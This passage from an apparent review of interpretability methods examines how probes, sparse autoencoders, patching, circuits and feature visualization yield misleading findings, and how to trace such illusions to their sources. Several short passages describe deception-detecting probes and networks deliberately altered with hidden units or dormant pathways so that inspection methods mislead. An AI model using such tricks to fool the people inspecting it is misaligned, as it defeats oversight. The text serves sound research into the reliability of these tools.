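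The visualization entry under scores is thin because people usually judge pictures by eye, which leaves few scores to study. The models in that test had also failed to learn their task. An empty cell would not have shown that visualization is free of this problem.

### Narrow data and unnatural activations

Narrow data causes problems in every family of methods, because they all start from a sample of inputs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deception by language models. They created the training examples by instructing a model to be honest or deceptive, and the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' performance.

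Circuits can depend just as heavily on the prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found circuits in GPT-2 for individual prompts about singular and plural verbs, then swapped the circuits of two prompts. On one prompt, patching its own circuit scored 0.07, while patching the other prompt's circuit scored −0.22. A negative score means that patching had the opposite of the intended effect.

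*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that the best possible dictionary must meet. For example, no entry should be active only when some other entry is active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their own training data, but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar to it.

Visual traits often occur together in images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found that top-activating photographs of closely related categories don't show which trait an SAE feature represents. The team instead turns the feature up or down, converts the result back into an image and looks at what changed. This avoids the problem of co-occurring traits but introduces the risks of intervention.

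Unnatural activations are a common problem in patching, in steering with SAE features and in synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues used them to make feature visualization misleading. They added units to a standard image classifier that stay at zero unless a response exceeds its highest value on photographs. Synthetic images exceed that value because they are optimized to produce the strongest possible response. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, while the classifier's accuracy did not change. The hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models work on the same principle, so patching can mislead for the same reason as feature visualization.

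In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three SAE features together, and the model's answers on unrelated tasks collapsed into placeholder text. Suppressing one feature at a time left those tasks intact. So did changes along random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount as the joint suppression, so the size of the distortion alone doesn't explain the collapse. Someone who tested the features separately would have thought them dispensable, as also happens with attention heads that have backups.

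### Components that do the work themselves

Probes, alignment maps and dictionaries are all trained, and each can supply something that the network does not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this for a transcoder in a deliberately simple case. The original network computes the absolute value of each input number as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. A transcoder trained to imitate the network learned almost exactly these two pieces for each number. Olah then changed the training data so that one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5 percent of it. The transcoder now developed a feature that recognised this input and produced the matching output in one step.

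The original network processes that input like any other. The shortcut helps the transcoder because training rewards it for keeping few features active, and one feature can now replace three. The shortcut needs both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity, so it could go in either of two rows of the table. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims, but the example is simple enough to check by hand.

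This mechanism does not apply to the projection in the visualization column, because a projection onto a few dimensions cannot compute the missing answer. It misleads by discarding information.

### Sentiment in a random network

In all four families, a network with random weights can pass a test that seems to show learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. In each layer, they took the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether the values along them correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on better than chance.

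A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 200 tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00025.

The correction doesn't help with the probe, because the probe's success isn't due to chance. Even a random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so the probe can probably learn to tell a sentence containing "awful" from one containing "wonderful".

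A comparison with random networks tests whether training added anything to these traces. Researchers train the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with new random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper ran this test on a trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies, although the difference grew in later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers passed the test.

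A third test measured how well the locations of places on a map could be predicted from Pythia-160M's internal vectors. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model does add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

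A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, much of which can come from the words themselves. Passing the test also doesn't show that the probe detects the intended property. If training had made BERT better at representing the layout of a prompt, a probe that detects only layout could do better on BERT than on every random copy.

### From presence to use

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the term "rung mismatch" for evidence that is too low on Pearl's ladder of causation for the claim it is used to support. The most familiar example is inferring that a network uses information because the information is present in it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers avoid this mistake by using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter.

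Dictionary learning can lead researchers to the same inference. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the SAE directions with the largest regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a direction's activity predicts an outcome, then steered slightly along them. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. Coefficients had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the setting, and 50 percent is no better than chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise found that few features offer stable control along a single direction.

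Saliency and attention maps encourage viewers to make the same mistake by assuming that whatever is highlighted decided the answer. Patching mostly avoids this mistake, but researchers can make a corresponding one by concluding from a component's effect that it performs a particular function.

### Errors specific to one family

Other errors are specific to one method. In ablation, a faithfulness score can change with the replacement values. In replacement models built from dictionaries, error terms can guarantee a perfect match. Gradient times input can never highlight a pixel whose value is 0. The shared mechanisms are harder to avoid because they come from things most methods need, such as a sample of inputs or a measure of success.

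Even a narrow error can be hard to notice, because the method still returns a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six such failures from one research programme on refusal and moral judgement. One concerns a test of whether a direction lies within a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content in the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

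At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, activations effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, so even an unrelated direction typically overlaps with the subspace by about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Directions that did concern morality scored 0.40 to 0.47, while 5 percent of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score for another direction, such as one for refusal, would therefore not show whether it was related to morality.

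Reblitz-Richardson established each of the six failures on only one or two of the programme's four models. As with the empty cells in the table, the lack of a reported failure in the other models may just mean that nobody has tested them for it.

### When methods agree

Both the correlations and the probe indicated that the random BERT represented sentiment, so agreement between methods does not always protect against illusions. *XALIGN* (2026) reasonably argues that agreement is still worth seeking because it makes an explanation less likely to be an artifact of one technique, though it doesn't prove the explanation correct. In that paper, several methods for explaining predictions about loans agreed on the role of factors such as a loan's size and duration.

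A second method gives less protection against error when it shares a source of error with the first. Suppose two methods are each wrong in 20 percent of studies. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4 percent of studies. If every error comes from a dataset that both methods use, both are wrong in the same 20 percent, so the second method adds no protection.

If a researcher studies grammatical number using only short sentences like "The keys are", a probe, a patch and an SAE feature label could all wrongly point to "plural subject". Adding more varied sentences would help, but a saliency map would not.

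Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) compared methods that score how much each position in a DNA sequence matters to a model. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4, and for one pair it was slightly negative. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such methods measure different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. Disagreement suggests an error only when the methods are meant to measure the same thing.

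### Heads that passed three tests

Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (June 2026) examined a case where several tests supported the same conclusion. Quirke searched three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for attention heads that carry the requested computation, such as "add" or "subtract". The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

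The first test zeroed out heads and checked whether this harmed one kind of prompt more than the others. The second used a simple probe to identify the kind of task from the selected heads' activations, with 76 to 93 percent accuracy for sets of five heads. The third restored a head's original activation after ablation and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the fourth, Quirke moved the activation into a prompt that required a different computation, to see whether the model would switch computations.

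In Qwen2.5-7B, setting five heads to zero made the right answers about clock times roughly 6.5 times less likely, while the factor for other kinds of prompt was at most 1.6. Restoring the most important of these heads at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage, compared with 6 percent at the answer's tokens.

Quirke then moved this head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The patch had evidently carried over general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add, although the first result alone looked like a successful transfer.

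The paper lists eight representative heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests and mattered mainly while the model was reading the prompt. All eight failed the fourth test. For three of them, the controls showed a similarly broad effect, and for the other five the effect was close to zero or negative.

The first three tests are less independent than they look. If setting a head to zero causes damage, restoring its activation at every token must undo that damage, so the third test only adds information about where the head matters. A probe could also recognise the task from general information about the prompt. We would therefore expect all three results from a head that carries context but performs no particular computation.

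Despite these failures, the heads may still help to select a computation. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and the test may miss some real signals. A direction already known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

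### Two methods that survived scrambling

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, January 2026) is a post-mortem of a project in which two popular methods failed. The researchers wanted to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They first looked for such relations in attention maps. The maps still looked linguistically meaningful after the researchers shuffled the words' vectors, swapped positions or added noise, though the paper gives no measurements of this. By the middle layers, the activations at each position had also become mixtures of several words, so a line in the map from "Labradoodle" to "dog" need not connect those two words.

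The second method, property inference, trains a simple model to predict from a word's vector the properties people associate with the word, such as "has fur". On a dataset of 541 concepts, it scored 0.25, close to the 0.27 it reached when predicting the properties from themselves. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, but their table gives 0.10 for the shuffled ones. The scores are closer when each is divided by the highest score available in its case, which gives 77 percent for shuffled properties and 93 percent for real ones.

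Their test of abstraction itself is more persuasive. They replaced the correct categories with random ones, as if a dog were a kind of vehicle, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Some of this stability is unsurprising, because the other properties stayed the same. But a high overall score is still weak evidence that the model has the categories right. A researcher might count a line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" and a high property score as two separate signs that the model understands the relation, although neither depends much on the relation being there.

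## Can every illusion be traced to one source?

Researchers can trace some illusions to a single source. Others occur only when two sources are present together, and some occur even though every part of the study works as it should. The basic method for finding a source is to change one part of the study, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the finding still holds.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

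In a hypothetical example, a researcher claims that one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents apology. The ten texts that activate it most are customer-service emails that apologise. The label "apologies" scores 0.9 on the usual test of feature descriptions. When the researcher turns the feature up to five times its highest normal value, the model starts apologising.

To test whether the data is the source of the illusion, the researcher searches novels and court transcripts for the texts that activate the feature most strongly. If these are full of phrases like "with respect" and "would you be so kind", the feature responds to formal politeness, which nearly always came with an apology in the emails.

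To test the intervention, the researcher sets the feature to a value it reaches on real apologies. If the model no longer apologises, the earlier effect depended on the unnatural value.

The stand-in model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the researcher trains a second SAE on the same activations, starting from different random weights. If the second SAE has no apology feature, the feature may come from the first SAE and not from the network.

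The researcher checks the score with a harder test that mixes apologies with texts that activate similar features, such as those for regret and condolence. If the score falls from 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, the usual test was too easy.

The remaining source is human inference. A researcher can check for this kind of error by asking a colleague who has not seen the feature's label to read the same results and say what the feature does. If the colleague answers "complaints about deliveries", the researcher may have settled on "apology" too soon.

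Some of these changes alter more than one thing. New texts leave the SAE as it was, but a new SAE has new features, which need their own top texts, labels and intervention values. A finding can also fail because the replacement is worse. For example, a badly trained SAE would miss a real apology feature. A finding that holds on novels might still fail on film subtitles, so one successful replacement doesn't rule out the data as the source of the illusion.

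### Dictionary or description?

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses one part of this problem. It presents a tool that helps researchers decide whether a bad explanation of an SAE feature comes from a problem with the dictionary or with the language model that wrote the explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues tried the tool on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had descriptions from three language models, and each description had three scores.

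Users first compare pairs of similar features and set aside any pairs that divide a concept arbitrarily. They then check whether the descriptions of the remaining features match the texts that activate them. When a description doesn't match, they look for a pattern it missed, either in the form of the words or in their context. If they find one, the description is probably bad. If the texts have no pattern, users attribute the mismatch to the dictionary.

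Comparing two features can reveal problems that examining either one alone would miss. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another on "state". Both had accurate descriptions, but the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", and an expert judged the division arbitrary.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool. They labelled a small number of features by hand, and a classifier used those labels to label the rest. All three concluded that the dictionary was the main problem. In their results, 43 to 46 percent of features had no coherent pattern, while only 5 to 9 percent had a coherent pattern that the descriptions missed.

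To check the labels, one of the tool's developers made reference labels, with help from a language model, for the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The measure was macro-F1, which is the average of the scores for the five categories. Each category's score combines the share of features placed in it that belong there with the share of features belonging there that were placed in it. A perfect score is 1.

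| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores, no experts | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts and the classifiers | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand labels alone | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's labels alone | 0.23–0.29 |

The improvement from one expert to three came mostly from replacing the classifier's labels with hand labels, so we can conclude little about teamwork from it. With three experts, every feature in the reference set had a hand label. The diagnosis of the other 16,000 or so features depends entirely on the classifier. The classifier may do better on those than the table suggests, because many of the hand-labelled features were ones the tool had picked out as ambiguous, but nobody has checked.

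The experts found 67 to 87 percent of the features without a pattern, while the automatic method found 10 percent and classified 58 percent as well explained. The automatic method did better on arbitrary divisions, the other kind of dictionary failure, where it found 77 percent of the features involved, compared with 23 to 44 percent for the experts.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool can identify the main kind of failure but is unreliable about individual features. Even the conclusion about the main kind of failure needs some caution, because the experts saw at most twenty activating texts per feature, and a feature that looks patternless might have several meanings or matter mainly for what the model writes next. Retraining the SAE and checking whether the failures disappear would be a direct test, but the researchers left that for later work. Human inference can also mislead the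 diagnosis, as when one expert read the descriptions before the texts and later reversed three decisions.

### When two sources combine

If an illusion needs both narrow data and a flexible probe, changing either one removes it. If one researcher changes the data and another changes the probe, they will blame different sources, both with good evidence. The shortcut in Olah's transcoder, for example, appeared only with both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also attributes the sentiment found in a random BERT to two causes, a missing correction for multiple tests and the gap between what a probe can read and what a network computes.

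The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose that narrow data or a biased reader would each be enough to produce the "apologies" label.

| | Reader expects apologies | Reader has no expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Emails only | Wrong label | Wrong label |
| Varied texts | Wrong label | Right label |

If a researcher starts with both the emails and the biased reader, changing only one of them still produces the wrong label, so the researcher may conclude that neither is to blame. Ablating attention heads one at a time misses backup heads for the same reason.

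Testing combinations solves this but takes more runs. If each of the five ingredients has two versions, changing one at a time takes six runs, including the original. Also testing every pair of changes brings the total to 16, and testing all combinations takes 2⁵ = 32.

### When several explanations fit

Sometimes an illusion arises even though no part of the analysis is faulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit that still gives the right output when everything outside it is set to 0.

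A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size and play identical roles. The data include every possible input, the ablation works as intended, and the score is correct.

Further interventions can distinguish between the circuits. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both A and B predicts the output correctly for every such intervention.

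The score was good evidence that A is sufficient, though one could still call it too weak. Readers go wrong only if they conclude that A is the only mechanism. That is an error of human inference, but so is every illusion in this sense, because a result becomes an illusion only when someone claims too much from it. Attributing all such cases to human inference would therefore not help researchers decide what to fix.

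Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including

(a or b) and not (a and b), and (a and not b) or (b and not a).

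The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. In the first algorithm, "a or b" and "not (a and b)" are both 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the intermediate values don't distinguish the two inputs. In the second, "a and not b" is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1).

The researchers matched the intermediate steps of each algorithm to neurons and tested the match by patching. They found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm, for which the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They also worked in the other direction, removing parts of the network to find every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

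As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks with none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring sparser circuits did not reduce the candidates to one.

These counts make the explanations seem more different than they are. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Two differ only in the last gate, which is "not u" in one and "v and not u" in the other. The two gates give different outputs only when u and v are both 0, which never happens in that circuit.

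In the same network, only four of the 56 candidate formulas tested had a valid mapping. Two of the four describe the same computation on the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, and the other two add a redundant step. The two XOR algorithms in the main example conflict more seriously.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, but the researchers could not search the rest. Small networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those trained on one, up to about four gates. A language model performs far more tasks than these small networks, but it also has far more components, and these experiments don't show which difference matters more.

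Méloux and colleagues also consider whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation is only meant to predict a network's behaviour, two that always agree may be equally good. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on a new one. In the network with A and B, someone who believes A is the whole mechanism will fail to disable the behaviour by removing A.

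### Sorting by the kind of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies failures by what kind of error they are instead of where they enter. For an explanation e and a chosen set of questions about the network, it defines

L(e) = the average error of e's answers over all the questions.

Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted form has a high L. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations share the lowest L. Estimation error arises because researchers see only a sample, so the explanation they choose may depend on the particular prompts or random starting weights. In the fourth failure, the claim doesn't match the quantity measured, so a low L is evidence for a different claim.

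The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and divides it into underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that fit a model to observations, because many models can fit the same observations. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by using simpler probes. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and patching, and arises when a network has several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behavior. The remedy is to test more interventions.

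The four kinds of error cut across the five sources. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Source | Estimation error | Misspecification | Non-identifiability | Claim mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Circuit based on too few prompts | One average for opposite effects | Test questions always share a layout | One corpus, claim about all text |
| Intervention | Effect above 100%, within the error range | Separate effects added up, though features interact | Either of two pathways is enough | Unnatural activation, claim about normal use |
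| Stand-in model | Features vary with starting weights | Too few dimensions to represent depth | Flexible map fits rival algorithms | Transcoder shortcut, claim about the network |
| Score | Many tests, no correction | 100% on average, wrong on each prompt | One label fits 101 features | Accurate label, claim about learning |
| Human inference | Pattern seen in ten random sentences | One label for a feature with several meanings | One of 85 circuits called "the" circuit | Readable tense, claim that it is used |

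Knowing the source therefore does not tell a researcher what to do. If a circuit was identified from too few prompts, more prompts of the same kind will help. But if all the test questions share a layout, more of them will only make the researcher more confident, and questions with a different layout are needed. Knowing the kind of error isn't enough either, because a claim mismatch might require a gentler intervention or only a weaker claim.

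Some cases could go in more than one column. SAE features that vary with the starting weights count as estimation error if more data would make the SAEs agree, and as non-identifiability if it would not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies the dormant pathways found by Makelov and colleagues as overdetermination. This is debatable, because a dormant pathway would not take over if someone removed the active one. Claim mismatch seems a better description, since the experiment measures what a patch can do, while the claim is about what the network normally does.

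### Sorting by the claim or the method

Joshi and colleagues first check whether the evidence is on a lower rung of Pearl's ladder than the claim as worded. If both are on the same rung, they ask whether the evidence rules out other answers, which is again the question of identifiability. A researcher can make the first check without a new experiment, and can often fix a mismatch by rewording the claim.

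A pilot study used a language model, with human oversight, to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording was stronger than the method supported in 54 percent of claims, or 47 percent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overstatements. When seven models classified the same claims from a fixed set of instructions, the share rated as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 percent.

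Much depends on what ordinary verbs mean. In the instructions, "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures the risk that readers will misunderstand, not how many findings are wrong.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades whole methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four methods it grades meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models are networks trained to base their answers on concepts that experts have chosen.

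| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The grades are the researchers' judgements, and they hide large differences between studies that use the same method. The "yes" for probing looks generous. Lee and colleagues want a reproducible interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs too, and many probes that were accurate on familiar data have failed on unfamiliar data.

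Their standards are more useful for planning the next experiment. In one of their examples, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Both readings fit the training data equally well, but they imply different behavior for a female doctor or a male nurse.

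The classifications are compatible here. The source of the illusion is the data, and the kind of error is non-identifiability. The two readings can be tested because they make different predictions.

### Cases that fit poorly

The five sources are all parts of a study, but the network itself can also cause an illusion. Geirhos and colleagues altered an image classifier so that feature visualization would produce misleading pictures. One can blame the synthetic images, because they activate the hidden units, but the same method would have produced different pictures for the original classifier. The statistical scheme covers the mismatch between picture and claim, but not the fact that someone planted it. This omission matters to anyone inspecting a model whose developer might want to hide something, because a method that works on ordinary networks may fail on that model.

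The "sta" and "state" features are awkward for another reason. Their descriptions are accurate, so any error must be in how the SAE divides the words. But a separate feature for "state" might be useful, since it is a common word with meanings of its own. Whether the division is arbitrary depends partly on what the researcher wants the dictionary for, so retraining the SAE would not answer that question.

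Both schemes also need some agreement about what counts as a correct explanation. In the dispute over dormant pathways, the choice of axes determines which direction in the three-unit network counts as misleading. Until researchers agree on which description to use, they can't say whether there was an error or which ingredient introduced it.
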